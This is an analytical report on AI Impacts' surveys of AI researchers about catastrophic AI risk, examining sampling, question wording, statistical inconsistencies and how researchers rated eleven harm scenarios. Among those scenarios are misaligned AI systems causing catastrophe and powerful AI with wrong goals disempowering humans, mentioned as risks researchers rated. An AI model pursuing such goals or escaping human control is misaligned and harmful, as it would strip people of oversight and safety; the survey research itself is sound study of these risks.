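# Expert surveys on specific AI catastrophe scenarios, and whether experts agree on more than the overall risk figure

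## The surveys, who answered them, and what agreement would mean

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. It asks AI researchers about the pace of progress, what future systems will be like, and the good or harm they may do. The survey is best known for one number, the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In this report, "headline estimate" means that probability, whether it comes from one respondent or summarises a group. In January 2024 the press reduced the autumn 2023 survey to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

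A headline estimate leaves out how the catastrophe would come about. One expert may answer 5% because she expects somebody to engineer a virus with the help of an AI system, while another may answer 5% because he expects machines that nobody can control. A precaution that reassures one of them could leave the other as worried as before. A shared headline estimate therefore does not establish scenario-level agreement, which is agreement on which events would lead to catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that it is not entirely clear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents imagine, and that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than disempowerment, which means humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future.

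### Four waves of one survey

AI Impacts can email an invitation to anyone with a recent paper at one of its chosen venues, whether or not they have worked on the risks of AI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added ICLR, a third machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the journal JMLR.

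| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat above the 2023 rate |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | All reachable 2022 authors at the six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the six venues | 2,052 replies, 1,580 analysed | 10% |

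*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported those of 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very close to those of the full sample, which suggests that the change in recruitment venues between 2022 and 2023 did not spoil comparisons over time.

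AI Impacts collected answers for the newest wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which appears to conflict with the 2,778 respondents in the 2023 wave. The sampling details come from press reports, not the paper itself. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and then removed the people it had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who replied on these figures. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also says that about a tenth of those contacted replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team cautions that the sample probably includes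 too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

In every wave, each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. To keep it short, most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, about 1,345 people rated a list of worrying scenarios, while about 650 judged what AI systems will be like in 2043. A random half of respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by a fixed year, and the other half gave the year by which its arrival would reach a fixed probability. Because assignment was random, each small group is a fair sample of everyone who took part, and a low count on one item (one question, with its exact wording and answer scale) doesn't mean that people refused to answer it. In 2023, respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. In the smaller 2022 wave, only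 about 150 people answered each version of the extinction question, and 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023.

### The vocabulary of the results

Several questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and should consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anybody adopts them. They estimate the date of HLMI on the assumption that scientific work continues without major disruption. They judge how good or bad HLMI will be for humanity on the assumption that it will exist at some point. A respondent can therefore think HLMI is very distant and still give a high probability of disaster once it arrives.

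Surveys summarize their results with a few figures, including the median, the mean and the interquartile range. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the ordinary average, and a minority of very high answers can pull it well above the median. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, from a quarter of the way up the order to three quarters. This range can be very wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, cites a 2025 panel on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

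None of these figures can show scenario-level agreement by itself. Suppose three respondents each estimate the overall risk at 6%. One attributes all of it to engineered viruses, one to a permanent dictatorship that AI makes possible, and one to an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The median and mean are both 6% and the interquartile range is zero, which suggests perfect agreement, even though two of the three respondents put each cause at 0%.

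### Three tests of agreement

Each respondent's estimates for specific causes should be consistent with their overall estimate. The probability of catastrophe from any cause cannot be lower than the probability of catastrophe from the likeliest cause. If the list of causes is complete, it also cannot be higher than the sum of their probabilities, and it equals that sum when no two causes can occur together. Group medians can break these rules even when every respondent's answers follow them. In the example above, the mean for each of the three causes is 2%, and these add up to the overall mean of 6%, but the median for each cause is 0%, so the medians add up to 0%. A mismatch in a table of medians is therefore evidence that respondents were inconsistent only after this explanation has been ruled out.

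Checking whether respondents rank the causes alike requires several ratings from the same person. If 70% of a group worry about misuse (harm that people cause deliberately with AI) and 70% worry about authoritarian control, those percentages don't show whether the two majorities are largely the same people or only partly overlap. The 2023 data allow a partial check, because nearly everyone who rated the scenarios also gave a headline estimate, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers. But the survey often gave a respondent only one of several topics, so for many pairs of topics, no respondent answered both.

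Experts with different headline estimates may disagree about mechanism, timing or only degree. If one expert's estimate is 1% and another's is 20%, they may expect different things to go wrong. They may also expect the same thing at different dates. If a question covers only the next hundred years, someone who expects dangerous AI in 2200 will give a low answer without thinking the technology is safe. Or the two may have the same events and dates in mind and disagree only about how likely the last step is. ESPAI was not designed to separate these cases. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, comes closer because experts and practised forecasters answered questions about separate causes, severities and dates.

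### How independent the answers are

Agreement among 2,778 researchers is strong evidence if they each reached their answers independently, but much weaker if they took them from the same sources. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said so about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. In the year before it, ChatGPT had made AI a public subject and two open letters on the dangers of AI had drawn wide attention, so many respondents had probably seen the same arguments in the same news coverage.

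Grace and colleagues cite the 10.3% in the survey's defence, because it suggests that people with a cause did not respond in large numbers. As a more direct test, AI Impacts reports that among respondents who had thought about these impacts only "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that committed worriers are not responsible for the median. It is less reassuring about agreement on scenarios, because the answer "very little" came with the gloss "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who chose it can hardly have a worked-out view of how the catastrophe would unfold.

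A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion thread about the 2023 results, guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Grace has answered a related claim, that people who write 5% mean a far smaller probability. She points out that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that those numbers would then need shrinking too. Her answer counts against the claim that respondents meant one in a million, but 5% could still be a placeholder for a risk that a person takes seriously and has not examined.

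### Self-selection

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part in its survey. One critic argued that researchers with no worries about AI had probably ignored the invitation, and noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%. The AI Impacts rate is therefore ordinary, but the researchers who answered may still hold different views from those who didn't.

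The better defence is what the team did about the problem. In a pilot, it offered one group $50 and another nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. People who respond for the money are less likely to be responding because of their opinions. The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still recognise Grace's name or follow the links to earlier surveys, but when she varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, including those of organisations known for work on AI risk, she saw no systematic difference in response, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

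The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so any effect of the lower response rate in Asia would be to lower the headline risk estimate.

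Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to estimate the remaining bias in the *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thread. Researchers count as concerned here if they give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. If concerned researchers are *r* times as likely to reply as the rest, a share *s* among respondents corresponds to a share of *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)) among everyone invited. With *r* = 3, a 40% share among respondents would correspond to about 18% of everyone invited. Christiano thought a factor of three, or even two, was implausible because the invitation was so vague. The largest demographic differences were around a factor of 1.5, which would put the true share at about 31%, or at 50% if concerned researchers were less likely to reply.

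That correction is modest for the share at 10%, but the median is more sensitive. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI. The same formula with a factor of 1.5 reduces that share to 48%, which puts the median just under 5%. Nobody has shown that opinion affects who replies this much. The comparison with non-respondents cannot rule it out, because it used public information (gender, region and citations), and their opinions about extinction are not public. Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's limitations and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to measure it. The sample could also be biased towards optimism, because people who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it, and a sample of published authors excludes those who never entered the field.

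### Sponsorship

Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders. Both also pay for work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so readers may suspect that the survey's results were shaped to suit them. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The paper also went through peer review, and the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance.

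The team's checks test whether anyone distorted the answers, but sponsorship and shared interests can also influence the choice of questions, which none of the checks cover. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Its sample and method differ from ESPAI's, and a person can give extinction a 5% chance while worrying more about something else from day to day. But researchers who estimate the chance of extinction when asked, and seldom raise the subject themselves, may not have a particular scenario in mind.

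## The overall risk questions and how wording changes the answers

Answers to AI Impacts' questions about extinction depend partly on the wording. Its 2023 survey had four questions about the worst outcomes. One went to every respondent, and the other three were variants of a single question, of which each respondent received one at random.

The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was for all respondents. Assuming that HLMI will arrive, they divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The headline estimate is the percentage they put on "extremely bad".

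The three variants all asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general item named "future AI advances" as the cause. The loss-of-control item named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year item repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

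| Item | 2022: mean, median (respondents) | 2023: mean, median (respondents) | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 14%, 5% (559) | 9%, 5% (2,704) | 38% |
| General | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) | 47% |
| Loss of control | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) | 51% |
| 100-year | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) | 41% |

The means are a better guide than the medians to how much the wording matters, although they are sensitive to very high answers. The median is 5% under the general wording and 10% under the loss-of-control wording, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more differs much less, at 47% and 51% (last column). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a median close to that gap can move from one side to the other when four respondents in a hundred change their answers.

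### A part larger than the whole

Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI advances of any kind, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet in 2023 the mean answer was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances of any kind.

Different people answered the two items, so chance could have produced some of this gap. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move the difference between two group means. If the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, and their answers have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the mean), the standard error is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂). The published standard deviations for 2023 are 23 points for the general item and 26 for the loss-of-control item:

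√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but with only 149 and 162 respondents its standard error was 2.7 points, so the gap was about 1.75 standard errors. That would be weak evidence on its own, but both gaps are in the same direction, and averaging the two waves, weighted by precision, gives about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

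This calculation probably understates the problem because it compares the gap with zero. A respondent who gives any weight to misuse should put the risk from loss of control below the total risk. If loss of control made up three quarters of the total, a general mean of 16.2% would imply a loss-of-control mean of about 12%, roughly seven percentage points below the mean AI Impacts found.

No respondent saw both versions, so the inconsistency is between the two groups' answers and not necessarily within any one person's. Because respondents were assigned at random, the two groups are samples of the same population. If everyone in that population would give the part no higher a figure than the whole, the mean and median for the part could be higher only by chance. (Medians for separate causes need not add up to the overall median, but they do follow this rule.) Some of these researchers would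 therefore probably have contradicted themselves if AI Impacts had given them the two versions months apart. They might well have noticed the contradiction if they had seen the versions side by side.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar error, which they called the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that contains it. A named mechanism is easier to imagine. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" has to think of a scenario herself, and may not do so in a survey that takes about 16 minutes, while "human inability to control" already includes the outline of one.

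Another possible explanation is that some respondents took the loss-of-control item as a conditional question about how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI. Somebody who read it that way could answer 60% while thinking loss of control unlikely. The spread of the answers fits this reading, since the middle half of respondents covered 29 percentage points on the loss-of-control item and 19 on the general item. The wording therefore seems to have stretched the upper part of the range more than it moved the centre. But a vividly described mechanism could have the same effect, and the published summaries are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

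Either way, the 19.4% does not measure how much of the total risk researchers attribute to loss of control. It is 3.2 percentage points higher than the general figure, so subtracting it would leave a negative risk for misuse and all other causes.

The 100-year item does not have this problem, because it covers less than the general item and its mean is 1.8 points lower. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors and mainly concerns timing. Across the three wordings, the mean ranged from 14.4% to 19.4% within one population in one month.

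### A lower risk when HLMI is certain

In 2023 the mean estimate was 9% when the question assumed that HLMI arrives and 16.2% without that assumption. One would expect the opposite, since the most capable systems worry people most. The standard error of each mean is well under one point, so chance does not explain the difference.

Take a single respondent who holds exactly these two views, and let *h* be her probability that HLMI ever exists. Her overall risk has to satisfy

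overall risk = *h* × (risk if HLMI arrives) + (1 − *h*) × (risk if it never does)

If *h* is 50%, she must put the risk in a world without HLMI at about 23%, and if *h* is 90%, at about 81%. The 81% figure implies that AI is nine times as dangerous if it never reaches human level as it is if it does, which few people can believe.

The two figures are still not strictly contradictory. A weaker AI system could help someone destroy humanity before HLMI exists, in which case HLMI would never be built. That catastrophe would count towards the general item but not the HLMI item, which assumes that HLMI is built. A respondent who feared early misuse above all could therefore defend a higher figure on the general item.

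More ordinary differences between the questions probably account for most of the gap. The general item explicitly covers disempowerment, whereas the HLMI item gives extinction as its only example of "extremely bad". A researcher who expects machines to run the world tolerably well might count that as disempowerment on the general item but as "on balance bad", or even good, on the HLMI item. The HLMI item also makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they consider the good outcomes as they answer, whereas the general item asks for a single probability and lists no alternatives. On the HLMI item, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still put at least 5% on "extremely bad".

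Format cannot fully explain the gap, because the same two items were less than two points apart in 2022, with means of 14% and 15.7%. The gap widened in 2023 because the HLMI mean fell by five points while the general mean did not change.

Grace and colleagues note that answers to the HLMI item were close to those on the extinction variants. They suggest that the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were mostly extinction or comparable disempowerment. The medians support this, but the 2023 means don't. Comparing each respondent's two answers would be a better check, and the published data make that possible.

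### Two outcomes in one answer

The question asks for a single probability of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers two different outcomes. A researcher who fears that everyone will die can therefore give the same answer as one who fears that humans will survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any say in what matters. The survey is consistent with a mean probability of extinction itself anywhere from zero to 16.2%. Portfolio warns about this, but press reports still presented the median as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

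"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. If AI made a dictatorship permanent, almost everyone would lose power, but a few humans would still be in charge. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether the human species would have lost power in that case. They also had to judge how bad a loss must be to count as "similarly" severe. A respondent who counts milder losses will give a higher probability than one who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

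### From 2016 to the newest wave

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes between waves are unlikely to come from wording. The median for "extremely bad" on the HLMI item was 5% in all three waves, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. A separate team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019, using the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that its 524 participants gave "extremely bad" a median of 2%, so the figure has varied somewhat even with the wording held constant.

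Whether researchers appeared to become less worried about catastrophe between 2022 and 2023 depends on the survey item. On the HLMI item, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answers to the general and loss-of-control items moved by about one percentage point or less, in opposite directions.

For the newest wave, from December 2024, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general item, up from 16.2% and 5% a year earlier. The doubling of the median again overstates how much the answers shifted. Combining all three extinction variants, Portfolio reports 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%, and 51% of them were at 10% or more. The same combination for 2023, worked out from the table above, has a mean of about 16.6%, with 47% at 10% or more. If AI Impacts divided respondents among the variants in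 similar proportions both times, the mean rose by about 1.6 points. That is roughly two standard errors if the answers were as widely spread as before, so researchers probably did become somewhat more worried.

The combined figures don't show whether the loss-of-control item still draws higher estimates than the general one. If half of the respondents again saw the general item, the other two variants must have averaged about 18.1%. That average could come either from a high loss-of-control mean and a low 100-year mean, which nearly produced it in 2023, or from two means close to 18%.

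One commentator read quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% off a chart dated December 2024. The chart could show the newest wave or the 2023 data, which AI Impacts reanalysed with new charts in a post of 16 December 2024, but the quartiles fit the newest wave better. In 2023, only the loss-of-control item had a median as high as 10%, and its interquartile range was 29 points, compared with 24 for the commentator's figures. In the newest wave, 51% of the combined answers were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%, which matches the commentator's median and upper quartile. The chart therefore most likely combined all three wordings, though it may show only the general item, whose median was also 10%.

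### Percentages, odds and a factor of a million

All three extinction variants changed the description of the event but kept the same answer scale. Changing the scale can have a far larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Participants who saw example odds of other low-probability events gave much lower estimates.

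Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Differences in what people believed about AI could not plausibly explain a gap that large, especially between groups drawn from the same public. Many participants probably had no number in mind before they saw the question. On a percentage scale, 1% feels small, and anyone who wants to go lower has to use decimals. A list of events with odds of one in thousands or millions makes much smaller numbers feel normal.

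Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to the AI researchers they surveyed. They expect it to be smaller, because researchers know the subject and have quantitative training. That is reasonable, but the 2023 survey did not test it. It would be easy to test this directly by showing the example odds to only a random half of the respondents.

Some surveys don't ask for a probability, which creates another kind of ambiguity. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, mentioned by Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could agree or disagree, depending on what "plausibly" means to them.

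### Researchers who had thought more about it

Grace and colleagues have another argument against a large format effect. They say that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI had more practice in reasoning about unlikely events. If such practice lowered estimates, these researchers should have given lower ones, but they gave higher ones. In the paper's appendix, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Among the 621 who had thought about this "a little" or "very little", 34% did.

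The next table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for "extremely bad" in both groups. These results cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median is above 10%. Grace and colleagues printed the same conflicting figures in the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal article, so comparing the two versions does not resolve the conflict.

Across the whole sample, 38% of the 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave at least 10%. The two groups in the table would already account for about 1,000 of them, leaving about 30 among the other 970 respondents, or 3%. It is very hard to see why so few people who had done a middling amount of thinking would give at least 10%, when a third of those who had thought less and most of those who had thought more did.

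Two swapped numbers would explain the discrepancy. For the respondents who had thought most, the table gives 41% for extremely good outcomes and 71% for extremely bad ones. If these were swapped, the share for extremely bad outcomes is 41%. The two groups together then come to 38.5%, almost exactly the overall figure, and the remaining respondents come to about 37%, between the figures for the groups on either side. The medians also fit if the table counts answers of exactly 10%. The swap is an inference from arithmetic that the public data could confirm, but the 71% is not safe to quote.

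On the corrected figures, a modest link between prior thought and estimated risk remains, with a gap of seven points (41% against 34%), or about 2.9 standard errors. The extinction variants show a gap in the same direction, with a median of 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. With the swap, people who had thought more would also be slightly more likely than the others to give extremely good outcomes at least a 10% chance (71% against 68%), and their median for such outcomes was 15%, against 10% for the others. Those who had thought more would then put more weight on both extremes, and the caption would be wrong to describe them as much less optimistic.

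This doesn't establish that thinking about AI risk raises a person's estimate of it. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI risk a lot because it already worries them. The argument against a format effect is also weaker than it seems, because both groups answered on a percentage scale. We can infer little from the seven-point difference between them about what either group would answer after seeing a list of one-in-a-million events.

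AI researchers with long experience give slightly lower estimates. On the HLMI item, 57.8% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. It varied less with citations, at 56.3% among researchers with over 10,000. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures but slightly understates the difference by years in the field.

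## Eleven scenarios rated for concern: misuse, authoritarian control and misaligned goals

The extinction questions ask for a probability, and only one of them names a cause. In 2023 AI Impacts added a question about possible causes of harm, which asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They could answer "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern". The 2016 and 2022 waves did not include this question, so the answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

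The table follows the order of Grace and colleagues' chart, from most to least extreme concern. The third column, which is not in their chart, classifies the scenarios by who or what does the harm.

| Place in chart | Scenario | Source of the harm | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | People using AI | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | People using AI (mostly) | 79% |
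| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | People using AI | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by favouring certain individuals | Institutions and markets | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | People using AI | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | Institutions and markets | At least a third |
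| 7 | A powerful AI system whose goals were not set right causes a catastrophe | AI systems with the wrong goals | At least a third |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI systems and less with each other | Institutions and markets | At least a third |
| 9 | Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | Institutions and markets | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | AI systems with the wrong goals | At least a third |
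| 11 | Near-full automation of labor makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Institutions and markets | At least a third |

Grace and colleagues print percentages for six of the eleven scenarios and show the other five only as bars. They report in the preprint that six scenarios passed half, and according to a summary on the AI Impacts blog, all eleven reached at least a third. Five of the six that passed half have printed figures of 71% or more, so the sixth must be one of those shown only as bars, and the other four bars lie between a third and a half. The sixth is probably biased AI, which comes next in the chart. If so, both scenarios about misaligned goals fell short of half, and at least one of them did in any case.

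The chart places engineered viruses (73%) fifth, behind inequality (71%), presumably because it is sorted by the "extreme" answers alone. If so, more researchers chose "extreme" for inequality than for viruses. With 1,345 respondents, the standard error of each share is about 1.2 points, so the differences among the three scenarios between 71% and 73% could easily be due to chance. The seven-point lead of false information over manipulated opinion is too large to be chance.

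Only 2 to 22 people per scenario answered "I don't understand", and Grace and colleagues left those answers out. Respondents could also add their own scenario under "other". Just 115 did, and 75% of them (about 86 people) rated it a substantial or extreme concern. The blog summary lists "other" among the scenarios that at least a third of participants found seriously concerning, but those 86 people were about 6% of those who rated the list.

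### People, markets and machines

The two scenarios about misaligned goals, in which the AI system itself is the danger, rank below every scenario in which people use AI to do harm. The scenarios about institutions and markets range more widely, from inequality in fourth place to the loss of meaning in eleventh.

Some scenarios fit their group loosely. People spending their evenings talking to chatbots, for example, doesn't depend on anyone running an institution. The second scenario names AI systems as the manipulators of public opinion, so one respondent might picture a government's propaganda campaign and another a recommendation algorithm with unplanned political effects. A third might picture a system with its own aims, which would move the scenario into the group with misaligned goals. The wording does not require people to be behind the manipulation, but most of the 79% probably pictured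 them, since that was the familiar case in 2023.

Authoritarian control is misuse in the broad sense, because rulers would be doing the harm deliberately. But while a terrorist's virus could kill everyone, a dictatorship sustained by AI might kill relatively few people and last for centuries, so it counts toward the headline extinction estimate only for respondents who consider it disempowerment. Seventy-three percent of respondents rated each scenario as serious, so at least 46% (73 + 73 − 100) must have rated both that way.

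On average, respondents rated six or seven of the eleven scenarios as deserving substantial or extreme concern. This estimate comes from adding up the shares for all eleven, which total between about 610% and 700% when the limits above are used for the missing five. Respondents could rate many scenarios highly because a high rating for one, such as deepfakes, did not restrict their rating for another, such as viruses.

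When experts have to choose their main concerns, no single one gets a majority. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech named their top three concerns from a list of 24, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. The high percentages in the AI Impacts table show that hardly anyone dismisses these dangers, but that doesn't mean researchers share a main worry.

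The scenarios also differ in whether harm has to occur. One comes true if false information becomes easy to spread, and another if dangerous groups are able to make powerful tools, even if nobody believes a deepfake or releases a virus. In the seventh scenario, the badly set goals must cause a catastrophe. A respondent who thinks mainly about likelihood will rate that scenario lower, even if she considers AI systems with the wrong goals just as likely as terrorists with engineered viruses. A fairer comparison would use a scenario in which a group makes such a virus and causes a catastrophe with it.

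The tenth scenario, in which AI systems "reduce the role of humans in making decisions", is vague. It could mean anything from too much reliance on hiring software to the permanent end of human control. Respondents who pictured the mild version had good reason to rate it low, so its place near the bottom is poor evidence that researchers are unworried about disempowerment.

### What a "substantial" concern can be

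Grace and colleagues acknowledge the question's main limitation, which is that the answers don't show whether a scenario concerns a respondent because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both.

Two researchers could both rate the scenario about dangerous groups and engineered viruses as a "substantial" concern for different reasons. One might think there is a 60% chance that somebody will use AI to make a virus within thirty years, and expect the outbreak to kill a million people before doctors contain it. The other might put the chance of any such attack at 5%, but expect it to kill everyone.

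Multiplying probability by deaths gives the first researcher an expected toll of 0.6 × 1 million = 600,000 deaths. The second researcher's is 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million, over 600 times as many. Both can still sincerely call this a substantial concern, because the scale has only four steps and AI Impacts did not define any of them by a quantity such as expected deaths.

These two researchers agree in the published results, but their headline estimates would differ because the virus adds five percentage points to one person's probability of extinction and nothing to the other's. They would also want different precautions. Faster vaccines and better hospitals might be enough for the first, while the second would care almost entirely about preventing the attack. Conversely, two people with identical beliefs about viruses may tick different boxes because one of them reserves "extreme" for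 worries that keep her awake at night.

The ranking suggests that respondents considered both likelihood and severity. If they had judged by severity alone, an engineered virus and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system would surely have ranked above deepfakes, so likelihood must have counted for a good deal. But it can't explain the whole ranking, since biased AI was already a documented problem in 2023 and ranked below engineered viruses, which were still a prediction.

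Grace and colleagues compare the 47% of researchers who were seriously concerned about economic powerlessness in the AI Impacts survey with results from three public polls about jobs. In a YouGov poll that mentioned the replacement of jobs, 50% were concerned, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that mentioned mass unemployment, 68% were. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that the differences might partly reflect severity, because people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. That fits the lowest and highest figures, but mass unemployment is worse than the replacement of some jobs and drew more concern. Gallup also asked what people expected, not what worried them, and all three polls surveyed the public rather than researchers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people combine likelihood with severity.

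AI Impacts asked how much concern each scenario deserves, so a respondent might rate a serious danger lower because governments are already dealing with it, or rate an injustice higher because it is wrong, whatever its scale. The question measures reasonably well whether researchers think a subject merits attention. A policymaker can tell clearly from the results whether AI researchers would object to efforts to address the risks from deepfakes or bioweapons.

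### A low rank beside a high extinction estimate

Loss of control had the highest mean of any headline question, at 19.4% in 2023, but the two scenarios about misaligned goals ranked seventh and tenth of the eleven for concern. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called this an "extremely concerning chart" with worries "in all the wrong places". He argued that anyone who saw a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should be extremely concerned about it.

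The two results seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The concern ranking counts how many respondents are concerned, whereas a minority with very high estimates can account for much of a mean. On the HLMI item, one respondent in ten put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more, and their answers contribute at least 2.5 of the 9 percentage points in the mean.

Imagine a population in which 45% of researchers are seriously concerned about misaligned goals. Their average estimate on the general extinction item is 30%, and everyone else's is 5%. The overall mean is then

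0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 5% ≈ 16.2%

which is the figure AI Impacts found. Nearly everyone in this population could also worry about deepfakes, which would put false information far ahead of misaligned goals in the ranking. Yet misaligned goals could account for more than two thirds of the average extinction risk.

Now imagine a second population with the same concern ratings, in which concern about misaligned goals has nothing to do with extinction estimates. Instead, the 73% who worry about dangerous groups give an average of 20%, and the other 27% give 6%:

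0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 6% ≈ 16.2%

Here most of the risk could come from misuse. Both populations would produce the same published percentages and mean, although their members disagree completely about what is likely to kill everyone. Agreement that misuse deserves concern therefore does not show that respondents count misuse in their extinction figure.

The time limits also differ. The concern ratings cover the thirty years to 2053, whereas the loss-of-control question has no end date. The survey's combined forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Someone who expects such machines in 2070 can consistently rate misaligned goals a small concern for the next thirty years and still put the eventual risk at 20%. The time limit gives no such reason to rate deepfakes lower, because they already existed.

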